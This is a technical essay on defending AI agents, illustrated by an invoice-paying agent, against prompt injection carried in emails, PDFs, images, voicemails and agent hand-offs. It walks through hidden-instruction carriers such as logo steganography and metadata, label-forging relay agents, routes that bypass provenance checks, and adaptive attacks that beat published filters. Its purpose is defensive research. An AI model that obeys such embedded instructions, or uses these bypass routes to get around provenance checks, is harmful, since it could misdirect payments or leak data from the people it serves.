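Splitting a screenshot into regions by appearance is much less safe, because a web page can draw a convincing address bar or system dialog inside its own area. Foerster and colleagues exploited this kind of confusion with advertisements disguised as cookie notices. The software that assembled the screen has to supply the boundaries.

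The whole screenshot attached to the supplier's email belongs in one tier, because its sender could have edited any part of it, including the address bar. The company's own warehouse should know whether the goods have arrived, so it is a better source for that than the screenshot.

Sound is harder. If the clerk talks to the agent while a stranger talks nearby, the microphone records the sum of the two:

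recorded signal = clerk's voice + stranger's voice

The mixed audio doesn't show which part came from whom, so its label is the join of its sources' labels. This puts everything the clerk says in the stranger tier. The label may seem strict, but it reflects a real risk, since Liu, Li and colleagues found that models followed commands overlaid on a user's speech about half the time.

Software can try to separate the voices or recognise the clerk's, but the separated tracks are estimates that the stranger's speech can influence, and an attacker may be able to imitate the clerk. A headset and a push-to-talk button reduce the chance of picking up other voices but don't eliminate it. For payments, it is safer to treat speech as a draft. The agent shows the supplier, amount and account number on a screen, and the clerk confirms them by keyboard or touch. The stranger can't reach the keyboard or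 touchscreen, so the confirmation belongs in the instruction tier even though the speech does not.

### Signs that an agent ought to obey

Refusing all instructions in images can be dangerous. A delivery robot should stop at a "Do not enter" sign even if its user told it to go straight. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) use the term trust boundary confusion for the difficulty that arises when a user's instruction conflicts with one in the scene and the agent has no reliable way to decide which should prevail. A "Turn right" sign might steer a car around a roadblock, refer only to a car park, or come from an attacker who wants the car to go off a cliff. In their terms, an agent makes a fail-closed error when it ignores a sign it should follow, and a fail-open error when it follows one it should ignore.

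The researchers tested seven models on image editing and simulated household tasks by adding text to the pictures. Some of the text was helpful, such as a warning that the paint on a table was still wet. Some was misleading, such as an instruction to throw the user's credit card in the bin. They counted a text as successful if it moved the model's plan closer to the text's goal than to the user's.

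Most of the models could read the text, but it often didn't change their plans. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-4o followed 8% of the misleading texts and 65% of the helpful ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 11.5% and 9.3%. GPT-5 would look like the safest of the three on a benchmark that counts only attacks, but it would also have ignored a wet paint warning and put things down on the paint.

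The researchers then put two more models in front of the planner, one to extract any instructions from the image and one to judge whether to follow them. With both, the four commercial models followed at least 97% of helpful texts and at most 3.3% of misleading ones. The three smaller open models followed 90%, 91% and 38% of the helpful texts. Extraction without the judge made some models follow more misleading texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 5.5% to 36%, and Claude's from 11.5% to 29.1%. Turning words in a picture into plain text can evidently make models more likely to follow them.

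These models are old, and newer ones may balance the two errors better. A deeper problem is that the researchers define a helpful text by its consequences, and the judge can't see who wrote it. One of their helpful texts is a copyright notice that forbids changes to an image. Anyone can add a false notice, and a judge that checks only whether a warning is sensible would probably accept it.

Trust tiers offer a partial answer. The sign stays in the stranger tier because anyone could have put it up, but the company can let inputs in that tier make the agent stop or ask for help without letting them start anything new. A stranger's note that an invoice is in dispute could then delay a payment but not cause one. However, this lets strangers cause delays, and an agent can't always stop safely, as when a car in moving traffic may have to decide whether to turn.

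### What authentication proves

The company can move some mail out of the stranger tier by checking where it came from, but the available checks prove less than people tend to assume.

A digital signature on a PDF shows that someone with a particular cryptographic key signed a sequence of bytes, and that nobody has changed those bytes since. The company still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the supplier and nobody has stolen it. A validly signed invoice can also contain hidden text, because the signature covers the file and not its appearance.

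Email authentication checks the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending domain signs the message. DMARC then checks that a domain verified by either method matches the one in the "From" line. A pass shows that the message came through a system the domain's owner had authorised, but not who wrote it. A fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from the supplier's can pass all three checks, so the software must also compare the domain with the one in the register. A fraudster who has taken over the supplier's real mailbox passes that comparison too.

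A content credential is a signed record attached to a picture, recording or document. It identifies the device or program that produced the file and lists later edits. The credential shows that a particular signer made those claims, but the content can still mislead, as when a camera correctly signs a photograph of a doctored screen. Many programs drop the record when they save a new copy, so a missing credential doesn't show that a file is fake.

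A phone call is even weaker evidence of identity, because callers can falsify the number the recipient sees. If the supplier's authenticated email includes a voicemail, the authentication confirms who sent the recording, but not who is speaking in it.

Each of these checks can narrow down who could have shaped a file, but none shows that the contents are true or that the agent should follow instructions in them. An authenticated invoice can therefore enter the known-sender tier but not the record tier.

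### Data without a label

Developers will forget to label some tools. Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the bottom of the lattice. If a developer adds a tool that reads voicemails and forgets the label, joining its output with the rest of the context leaves the context's label unchanged, so the software behaves as if no stranger's words had arrived. The recording can then influence a payment, and the agent can send its contents to anyone, without anything looking wrong in the logs.

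The opposite default is to treat unlabelled data as untrusted and readable only by the current user. A forgotten label then leads to a blocked action, probably the first time someone tests the tool, and the developer can fix it in a minute. With Microsoft's default, the mistake may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds.

Microsoft has asked developers whether a stricter default would suit their agents. One objection is that an agent with 50 harmless tools might stop working until someone had labelled them all. A developer in a hurry might mark everything as trusted or turn the checks off, which would be worse than a few missing labels. The present default is also less dangerous for tools that only process labelled data, because their results inherit the labels of their inputs. It is most dangerous for tools that bring in new data, such as a web search, where a trusted query returns pages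 written by strangers.

For an agent that can make payments, the stricter default is better because labelling a tool is a small, one-time task for a developer, and a missing label can cost the company money. Better still, the software could refuse to load a tool until someone has labelled it, so that nobody relies on a default. OpenAI's Model Spec already takes the strict approach to instructions by giving a tool's output no authority until someone grants it.

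### Tiers for the invoice example

The email to the accounts department only appears to come from a known supplier, so it starts in the stranger tier. It moves to the known-sender tier if the sender's domain passes authentication and matches the register. In the table, "staff" means the clerk and the manager.

The new account number in the voicemail and the delivery status in the screenshot both stay in the stranger tier. The agent should take the account number from the register and look for proof of delivery in the warehouse's records.

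| Item | Tier | Reason | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | Instruction | Only the company's developers can change them | Staff and developers |
| Clerk's typed request | Instruction | The clerk wrote it, and outsiders can't type in that window | Staff |
| Text that the clerk pastes or forwards | The tier of its original author | The clerk delivered it but didn't write it | The original's readers |
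| Register entry | Record; known-sender for fields that verified suppliers fill in | Only authorised staff can change the other fields | Staff |
| Authentication result from the company's mail server | Record | The company's own server produces it | Staff |
| Email text, subject, sender's name and attachment names | Stranger; known-sender after the domain checks | Anyone can write to the mailbox | Staff, and the supplier once verified |
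| PDF invoice, including extracted text, page images and metadata | Same as the email | The sender controls every part, including what the page doesn't show | Staff, and the supplier once verified |
| Voicemail, as sound or transcript | Stranger | Authenticating the email doesn't identify the speaker | Staff |
| Emailed portal screenshot, including recognised text and decoded QR codes | Stranger | The sender could have edited any pixel, and the page may have included other people's content | Staff |
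| Screenshot that the agent takes of the portal | Stranger | Advertisements and comments share the image with the supplier's text | Staff |
| Order status that the browser extracts from the supplier's verified site | Known-sender | The supplier wrote it, and the browser kept it apart from other content | Staff and the supplier |
| Web page linked from the email | Stranger | The sender chose the address, and the site's owner can change the page at any time | Anyone if the page is public, otherwise staff |
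| Summary or stored note from another agent | The least trusted tier among its sources | Summarising doesn't remove a stranger's influence | Only people who may read every source |

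## Keeping the label attached through conversion and hand-off

The company can put the voicemail in the stranger tier as soon as it arrives, but the agent that makes payments may receive only a transcript, or another agent's two-line note about the transcript. The label is useful only if it reaches the payment agent along with that text.

### How a label gets lost

A transcription program turns a sound file into text. Unless a programmer has arranged otherwise, the next program receives that text as ordinary output from one of the company's own tools, with no sign that a stranger was speaking. Text recognition on a screenshot has the same effect, as do captioning, PDF parsing and QR decoding. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists as an open problem how to keep an instruction in an image from gaining authority just because a program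 turned it into text.

One easy mistake is to label a tool's output according to the tool's arguments. For example, a transcription tool's only argument may be a file name assigned by the company's own mail server. The transcript would then be labeled trusted even though the audio isn't, so the software has to look up the label of the file itself.

Models convert content too. When an agent's context fills up, many systems replace the history with a summary written by the model, which is called compaction. The summary can turn "The caller said that the bank details had changed" into "the supplier's bank details have changed". *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that every long session goes through this step, even if the agent has no memory feature. In long-term memory, a stranger's words can come back as the user's own history or preferences, according to *Memory Provenance Laundering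 in LLM Agents* (2026). By then, the text may contain no suspicious wording for a filter to find.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured a similar loss with 100 invented claims, each repeated on several web pages but originating from one weak source. GPT-4o, an older model, judged 97 of them correctly when asked directly, but its written summaries often lost that judgment. When the next step received only the summary, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3. The sources were unreliable rather than hostile, and everything was text, so the rates may not carry over to attacks.

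Software can't reliably restore a lost label later. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording of a stored note doesn't recover a source that an earlier step discarded. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites a proof by Louck that the software must record the origin when it writes the data.

### The inheritance rule

The output of a conversion step should get the label of its source. If the step has several sources, the output should get the join of their labels. Changing the format of content is no reason to trust it more and can be a reason to trust it less. An outside transcription service, for example, can read the recording and alter the transcript, so the label has to account for both.

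A pipeline has to apply the rule every time content changes form or moves:

- when software unpacks an archive, an attachment or an image inside a PDF
- when a program recognises, transcribes, captions, parses or decodes something
- when a model translates, summarises or compacts text
- when a program saves content to a file or memory, and when another reads it back
- when one agent sends a message to another

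### Decode-time provenance binding

Business emails often have a logo in the signature. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in three places in such a logo: the lowest bits of the pixel values, the image's frequency pattern and the file's metadata. The instruction becomes text only when a tool decodes the image, so a filter that searches the email misses it. A worker agent then passes the text on to the agent in charge.

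The two pixel-based carriers need a decoder that matches the hiding scheme, which an ordinary email summariser wouldn't have. The metadata carrier is more realistic because many programs read metadata routinely.

The defence, decode-time provenance binding, labels the text as it is decoded. It runs in the software that carries calls between agents and tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting the two. This software has a list of decode tools, such as text recognition and metadata readers, and a list of critical tools, such as payments and outgoing email.

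Whenever a tool returns something, the layer creates a record with six fields:

- *p*, the content
- *t*, the tool that returned it
- *τ*, the label, either trusted or untrusted
- *π*, the provenance, such as "decoded by the metadata reader"
- *δ*, the identifiers of the records that the tool used as inputs
- *σ*, a signature over the other five fields

The signature is σ = HMAC_k(p ‖ t ‖ τ ‖ π ‖ δ), where ‖ joins the fields. HMAC is a standard way to compute a short code from a message and a secret key k. Changing any field changes the correct code, and only the layer has the key, so agents can't forge or alter a record without failing the check.

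The label follows one rule:

τ = untrusted if t is a decode tool or any input is untrusted; otherwise τ = trusted

The condition on inputs is the join in a lattice with two labels. The condition on decode tools is cruder than the inheritance rule and can label safe content untrusted or unsafe content trusted. If the company runs text recognition on a contract that it wrote and scanned itself, the result is labelled untrusted. If an ordinary tool fetches the plain text of a stranger's email, the result is labelled trusted, because fetching text isn't decoding. The accounts department would therefore need to label everything from the mailbox on arrival and use the list of decode tools only as a second safeguard.

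The layer stores the records in a ledger that the agents can't edit, and gives the agents only the records' identifiers. For each context (one agent's running conversation), the ledger keeps a taint set, which lists the untrusted records that have entered that context. When an agent sends a message to another agent through the layer, the sender's taint set goes with the message.

Before a critical call, the layer:

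1. looks up the records behind the call's arguments, the records those depend on, and so on back to the original inputs
2. blocks the call if any signature is wrong or any record is missing
3. blocks the call if any of these records is untrusted
4. blocks the call if the taint set contains anything that nobody has promoted

The last step catches control-flow attacks, in which text causes a call without appearing in its arguments. None of the steps depends on what the text means, so rewording an attack doesn't help it get past them.

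### Results and the compromised relay

Yocam and colleagues combined the three carriers with eight ways of wording or encoding the instruction, which gave 24 payloads. Without a defence, all 24 led to a leak. A keyword scanner and a regex parser, which looks for patterns in text, each let through 15 (62.5%), while decode-time provenance binding let through none.

The agents ran on a model with only half a billion parameters, so the 100% figure doesn't predict how often a current model would obey a hidden instruction. The paper cites earlier studies in which hidden instructions worked on commercial vision models 24% to 32% of the time. The design blocks every critical call after any decoding, so the 0% figure mainly confirms that the code works as intended.

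A simpler defence, a taint baseline, also scored 0%. It marked decoded text as untrusted, using unsigned labels that passed through the agents with the data. This works as long as every agent passes the labels on unchanged. A compromised agent in the middle can change "untrusted" to "trusted", and the receiving system has no way to detect the change. With signed records, the altered label fails the signature check.

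A signature doesn't stop an agent from presenting the wrong record. In another test, a compromised agent wanted to export secrets because of decoded text, but presented a genuine trusted record from an unrelated configuration file. A check of the signature alone allowed the call. The ledger blocked it, because the decoded text was still in the taint set. The researchers removed each component in turn to see which attacks got through:

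| Component removed | Ordinary attack | Unrelated trusted record | Forged label sent to another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Marking of decoded text | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Signature | Blocked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Ledger | Blocked | Leaked | Blocked |
| Check before the call | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The researchers tested the unrelated record only within one system. A remote system that has the signature but not the ledger would presumably accept the record, since the local system accepted it once the ledger was removed. So two companies whose agents exchange signed records would still need a way to share the history behind them. They should also use public-key signatures, which the researchers suggest as an option, because anyone with the key to check an HMAC can also forge one.

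The defence blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number obtained by text recognition. An audited promotion of that number let the payment through, raising completion from 67% to 100%. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often real work would stall, but the invoice agent would stall on nearly every payment because nearly all of them start with a document that a program has converted.

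The promoted text also has to be small. A record covers everything a tool returned and can only be trusted as a whole. If text recognition returns the invoice number with the rest of the page, the company would need a separate tool that returns just the number in order to promote it alone.

### Calls that bypass the layer

The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the key stays in the layer, the list of decode tools is complete, every critical call passes through the layer, and the layer records everything that influenced the call. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, the attack succeeded. A company that registers its text-recognition tool but forgets its transcription program would be vulnerable to the voicemail in the same way. When the researchers added a harmless tool to the list by mistake, the layer blocked a legitimate call.

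The assumption about calls is the hardest to meet. An agent with a command line may be able to contact the payment service directly, without an MCP call. The layer can stop this only if the agent can't access the payment credential or the network blocks other routes. A model that processes the logo image directly also bypasses the decode list, because no tool returns any text.

Information can lose its label when it leaves the layer and comes back. If one agent paraphrases the voicemail in a chat window and the clerk pastes the paraphrase into another agent, the second agent's taint set stays empty. Yocam and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantee. They suggest treating everything an agent writes as untrusted once its context is untrusted, but they haven't tested this.

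Another option is to trace an agent's actions back to their sources afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which compares the meaning of texts in an agent's logs and tests whether an action would still have happened without a given source. On the paper's own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5% of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions, and 92.1% of its alerts were correct. This is useful for investigating incidents, but NeuroTaint reads the logs only after the agent has acted, and the paper excludes attacks through images and other media.

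The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, so successive requests can go to different copies of a server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Yocam and colleagues describe a ledger in memory and a key for each server process. If each copy kept its own ledger, one copy could decode the logo and another could approve the payment without any record of the decoding. The company should keep one ledger in the agent's own software or in shared storage.

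Servers can now carry information between calls by having the model pass back an identifier. If that identifier selects the taint set, the software around the model should attach it, because a model under an attacker's influence could pass the wrong one.

Even a complete ledger protects only actions. A hidden instruction can still distort the summary the clerk reads, and the clerk may act on the distorted summary.

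### Labels in Model Context Protocol messages

When a tool runs on another company's server, the label has to be sent in the message. MCP messages have a field called `_meta` for extra information, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that puts labels there, in both tool calls and results. Each label has a target written in JSONPath, a notation for identifying parts of a structured message. `$` means the whole message, and `$.arguments.account` means the argument named "account".

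In this format, the invoice agent could label a payment request as follows:

```json
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": {
      "integrity": "untrusted",
      "confidentiality": ["clerk", "manager"]
    },
    "$.arguments.account": {
      "integrity": "trusted",
      "confidentiality": ["clerk", "manager"]
    }
  }
}
```

The first label applies to the whole call, because the agent had read a stranger's files when it made the request. The second applies to the account number, which came from the register. This second label is justified only if the software copies the number straight from the register. If the model retypes the number after hearing the voicemail, the number is untrusted. A label also covers any smaller parts inside its target, and any larger parts that contain the target and have no label of their own.

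Fine-grained labels on results carry a similar risk. GitHub's MCP server gives each result a single label, even when the result lists items from several repositories. According to GitHub's documentation on pkg.go.dev, the agent can copy any of those items anywhere once they are in its context together. Separate labels help only if software separates the items before the model reads them. The documentation also marks the logs of automated jobs as untrusted because they can contain text from outsiders, even though GitHub's own system produces the logs.

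Other systems may ignore these labels. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) reserves several metadata keys but none for trust labels, so Microsoft uses its own key. In March 2026, the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that off-the-shelf software won't read a key it wasn't built to handle. A proposal for standard trust labels was still a draft at the time. The maintainers also warned that an untrustworthy server can send false information about its tools. The labels in Microsoft's example have no signature, so a recipient can't use one to check whether they were changed in transit.

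Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for servers that don't send them. For each tool, someone has to write a function that determines the label of the tool's result. For a transcription tool, the function would look up the recording's label and copy it to the transcript.

### Labels that stay with files

Many agents convert documents with a command line. The program pdftotext, for instance, reads a PDF and writes a text file, which normally has no connection to the label on the PDF. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, built a command line that keeps the connection. Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which it can observe every file the command opens and every site it contacts. It then computes one label:

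command's label = agent's context ⊔ labelled arguments ⊔ files opened ⊔ sites contacted

Everything the command prints or writes gets this label. Flowsh stores a file's label in its extended attributes, which are extra information that the file system keeps with each file, so the label remains after the command finishes, the agent's session ends or the computer restarts. Commands can't change the label. A file without a label gets a default that the company chooses.

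Flowsh also uses the labels to control what commands do. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until they pass a check, and checks network requests before sending them.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and software tasks and 19 attacks, running each three times. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model writes after it reads the malicious text. When nobody could approve exceptions, none of the 40 attacks that reached a model succeeded, whereas all 51 did in a permissive sandbox.

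However, Flowsh completed only 12 of the 33 runs that involved untrusted data, compared with all 18 that used only trusted data. The invoice agent's work always involves untrusted data. Adding a simulated approver raised overall completion from 59% to 88%, with about 1.2 approval requests per completed task, but this approver never made a mistake and a tired clerk would do worse.

The attacks came through emails, chat messages, web pages and similar sources, and none of those reported used images or sound. The rule should work for a voicemail too, since Flowsh only needs to detect that a transcription program opened the file. But Flowsh gives each file a single label, even if only part of the contents came from outside. The label also doesn't go with a file that is emailed to another computer.

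An agent's long-term memory needs similar protection. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs each memory entry, links it to the entries it came from and checks those links before a sensitive action.

### The logo and the voicemail from arrival to payment

Suppose the supplier's email passes the domain checks, so the PDF invoice and its logo go in the known-sender tier, while the voicemail stays in the stranger tier. One agent reads the mailbox and leaves a note for a second agent, which makes payments the following week.

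| Step | Logo | Voicemail |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives and passes the domain checks | Known-sender; staff and supplier may read it | Stranger; staff may read it |
| Software extracts the image and saves the sound file | Known-sender; staff and supplier | Stranger; staff |
| Text recognition and transcription produce text | Known-sender; staff and supplier | Stranger; staff |
| The mailbox agent writes one note about both | Stranger; staff | Stranger; staff |
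| Software saves the note to a file | Stranger; staff | Stranger; staff |
| The payment agent reads the note | Its context becomes stranger; staff | Its context becomes stranger; staff |

Any text hidden in the logo stays in the known-sender tier after decoding. It still can't direct a payment, because the company doesn't expect payment instructions in a logo. Once the mailbox agent combines the logo and the voicemail in one note, the whole note takes the voicemail's lower label. Separate notes would have avoided this if the agent had written each one without reading the other file.

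The payment agent now takes the account number from the register and asks to pay. Yocam and colleagues' check would block the request, because the note put untrusted text in the context. A check of the account number alone would allow it because the number is safe, but the note could still have influenced which invoice the agent chose to pay.

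## Letting the privileged model read untrusted media directly

Keeping labels attached takes work, and checks based on them often block legitimate tasks that involve untrusted data, which include nearly all of the invoice agent's tasks. The company could instead put the PDF, the voicemail and the screenshot directly into the privileged context and rely on the model to treat them as information rather than instructions.

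Letting the privileged model read untrusted media directly has real advantages. A model that sees the whole invoice can notice that the logo looks wrong or that the total doesn't match the line items. A design that hides the file from the planner may lose this ability. Nobody has to label tools or approve exceptions, and the agent gets safer whenever its developer releases a better model. *Render Before Reading* acknowledges that controls outside the model can give stronger guarantees, but describes them as heavy to build and integrate. Human clerks read strangers' letters without obeying them, and a model that can do a clerk's job might learn to do the same.

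### Training, markers and filters

Developers train models to continue the user's task when a document contains an instruction. They need a supply of effective attacks for this training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find such attacks through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models did so well on common robustness tests that the tests revealed little.

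Markers take even less work to add. The agent's software can put delimiters around untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it (sandwiching). But models largely ignored such tags in Ye and colleagues' probe experiments.

Filters examine the content before the model reads it. DataSentinel blocks documents that seem to contain an injection, PromptLocate deletes the suspicious passage, and DataFilter rewrites the document. In Anthropic's products, classifiers called probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them. A setting called auto mode adds a second classifier that can block the action the model then requests, so an attack has to get past both checks.

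Another approach reduces the influence of suspicious content inside the model. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token affects the processing of the others, and a mask can lower the weight of chosen tokens. Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, combine such a mask with filters for text and images:

1. A classifier scores each piece of text for signs of an injected instruction, and the software rewrites or removes the worst pieces.
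2. For images, the software recognises text, reads the metadata and looks for anomalies in each patch of the picture. It blurs or blacks out patches with low scores.
3. A ledger records the source, medium and trust score of every piece, including those that agents pass to each other.
4. A second filter checks the assembled prompt, and the mask reduces attention to any low-trust material that remains.
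5. A validator checks the model's output and requests a new one if low-trust content contributed much to it.

The framework detected 94% of injections, compared with 66% for safety fine-tuning, 61% for output filtering and 52% for keyword filtering. A measure of how much low-trust content influenced the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07, and accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%.

These figures are hard to interpret because Syed and colleagues don't name a dataset, state how many attacks they used or report a test in which an attacker adapted to the defence. The mask also requires control of the model's internals. Their prototype included GPT-4o mini, which they used through OpenAI's API, where customers can't change attention. The framework also has no component for sound.

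A deeper problem for the invoice agent is that the trust score, unlike an integrity label, reflects how much a passage looks like an attack and not who could have written it. A calmly worded sentence about a supplier's new bank account would probably score well even if an attacker wrote it.

### Adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

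The result undermines most of the evidence for filters and markers, because researchers had typically tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can see that the first email failed and write a different one. *Render Before Reading* concludes that a strong enough adaptive attacker gets around essentially all prompt-level, model-level and system-level defences. That is a fair warning about anything that relies on a model recognising an attack, but it is too sweeping for controls outside the model, since a check on an account number doesn't depend on how persuasive an email is.

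The result covers defences published by 2025, many of which ran on models much weaker than today's, so it doesn't show that training can never work. Researchers can test whether it still holds by attacking newer defences just as hard, and some now have.

### Rendering untrusted text as an image

*Render Before Reading* (September 2026) starts from the hypothesis that models obey an instruction in a picture less readily than the same words in text, because developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely through written examples. Images mostly appear in training as things to describe or answer questions about.

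The first test involved no attack. Six models received pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to reply with "HELLO" and to reply with "GOODBYE", one as text and the other as an image. When a model received only one of the two, it nearly always complied, whether the instruction was text or an image. When it received both, it was more likely to follow the text, by a ratio that ranged from 2 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 to 1 for Kimi-K2.6.

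Their defence, Pictionary, uses this gap. Before the model reads an untrusted document, the software renders the document's text in black on a white image and sends only the image. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions stay as text. Since the software usually can't tell which tool results an attacker might have touched, it renders all of them. The defence doesn't remove or rewrite anything, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

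The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. They built the first, DirectInject, which combines four kinds of document (an article, code, a résumé and an email) with 14 unwanted tool calls. For the second, AgentDojo, they used 130 pairs, each made up of a user task and an attacker goal. They tried seven fixed attack wordings on each pair and counted a success if any worked. The table gives percentages, first with text and then with images.

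| Model | DirectInject, attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo, user tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 90.4 → 90.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.8 | 70.5 → 62.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 92.7 → 92.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 → 0.0 | 29.2 → 7.7 | 71.4 → 64.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 → 0.0 | 14.6 → 0.0 | 50.3 → 43.6 |
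| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 → 55.4 | 83.1 → 41.5 | 77.7 → 87.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 → 46.4 | 90.0 → 49.2 | 63.8 → 52.0 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 → 58.9 | 60.8 → 22.3 | 88.8 → 90.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 → 7.1 | 50.8 → 12.3 | 84.7 → 84.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 → 64.3 | 32.3 → 23.8 | 87.1 → 72.7 |

Rendering never made attacks more successful, but it left Grok, Qwen and both Gemini models badly exposed.

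They then attacked the defence in three adaptive ways. One program used reinforcement learning to find short additions to an attack, and another used a language model to rewrite whole attacks after seeing the responses. Seven human experts, who could see which tools the model called, spent 144 hours on AgentDojo's banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 worked on at least one model as text or as an image.

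Finally, the researchers pooled all the attacks found by any of the three methods and replayed them against six models on the banking tasks. They counted a task as successfully attacked if any attack in the pool worked on it.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
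| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

This is the most relevant result for the invoice agent, which also pays bills on a user's behalf. GPT-5.5 looked almost immune to the fixed attacks, which succeeded 0.8% of the time across AgentDojo, but the pool succeeded against it on about a fifth of the banking tasks. Rendering lowered that rate by only two percentage points. It helped most on weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

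Pictionary also did better than the three filters in a smaller comparison. On GPT-5.4, three attacks found by the rewriting program succeeded in 87.5% of cases without a defence, 85.7% with PromptLocate, 69.6% with DataSentinel, 12.5% with DataFilter and 3.6% with Pictionary. The researchers didn't tune these attacks to each defence, so the ranking could change against an attacker who did.

### The costs of rendering

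Models sometimes misread characters. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, success fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6. An edit to a program has to quote the existing code exactly, so one misread letter can make a correct fix fail. On customer-service conversations, where small reading errors matter less, the same models lost about one to two points.

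An account number, like code, can fail because of one wrong character. *Render Before Reading* warns that errors in identifiers can show up as confident wrong answers, which is another reason to have software copy account numbers directly from the register.

Long documents cause another problem. When the researchers rendered long tool results as one tall image, Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate on the affected tasks dropped from 90% to 14%, often because Anthropic's API rejected the image. Splitting the text into pages raised the rate to 99%. Images also use more tokens than text, although rendering never more than doubled the total cost in the researchers' measurements.

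The gap between text and image attacks could also disappear. The researchers compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4% to 69.0%, but that of image attacks only from 0% to 4.8%. They then trained three open models on harmless instructions drawn as images. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points.

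Developers might unintentionally cause the same effect when they train models to operate a screen or take spoken requests. A company that relies on rendering would have to remeasure the gap after every model update.

### Images and recordings that a stranger made

Pictionary offers no protection when the stranger's content is already an image. For the invoice agent, it could cover the email body and the text that software extracts from the PDF, but not the portal screenshot or a scanned invoice.

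Pictures can still be dangerous. Chen, Tsai and colleagues designed the images that worked so often on GPT-5.5, whereas Pictionary's attackers could supply only words, which the defender's software drew in a plain font. The two studies also used different tasks and ways of counting, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Even so, an attacker who controls the pixels can choose the size, layout and surroundings of the words, and surroundings matter. Placing the same text in a mock page of search results lowered attack success by a further 6 to 8 points on three models.

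If models obey text more readily than pictures, text recognition and transcription may make them more likely to obey a stranger's words. This is an inference, because *Render Before Reading* converted text to images, not images to text. But it fits the finding by Chang, Xue and colleagues that some models obeyed misleading signs more often after the text was extracted.

The same may hold for sound. When the researchers repeated the DirectInject test with untrusted text converted to speech, attack success on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus fell from 50.5% to 15.8%. Transcribing the voicemail would turn its words back into text, the form of instruction that models follow most readily. The researchers present the audio test as a proof of concept, since it covered only two models and no adaptive attacks.

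Conversion can still remove altered pixels and disguised sounds, and it produces text that a program can search and label. A possible compromise is to convert the screenshot to text and then draw that text as a plain image. The attacker would no longer control the pixels, and the model would still receive the words as an image, where it is less likely to obey them. None of these studies tested this, and each extra conversion could misread a number.

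### Resistance in the newest models

The best counterargument to the 2025 result is the performance of the models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. The attackers' goals include leaking private data and making unwanted payments.

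Gray Swan estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts. For Fable 5.1, the rate was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most other developers' models were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's special protections against injection. The benchmark has grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks since the Opus 5 card, so scores in that card aren't directly comparable with these.

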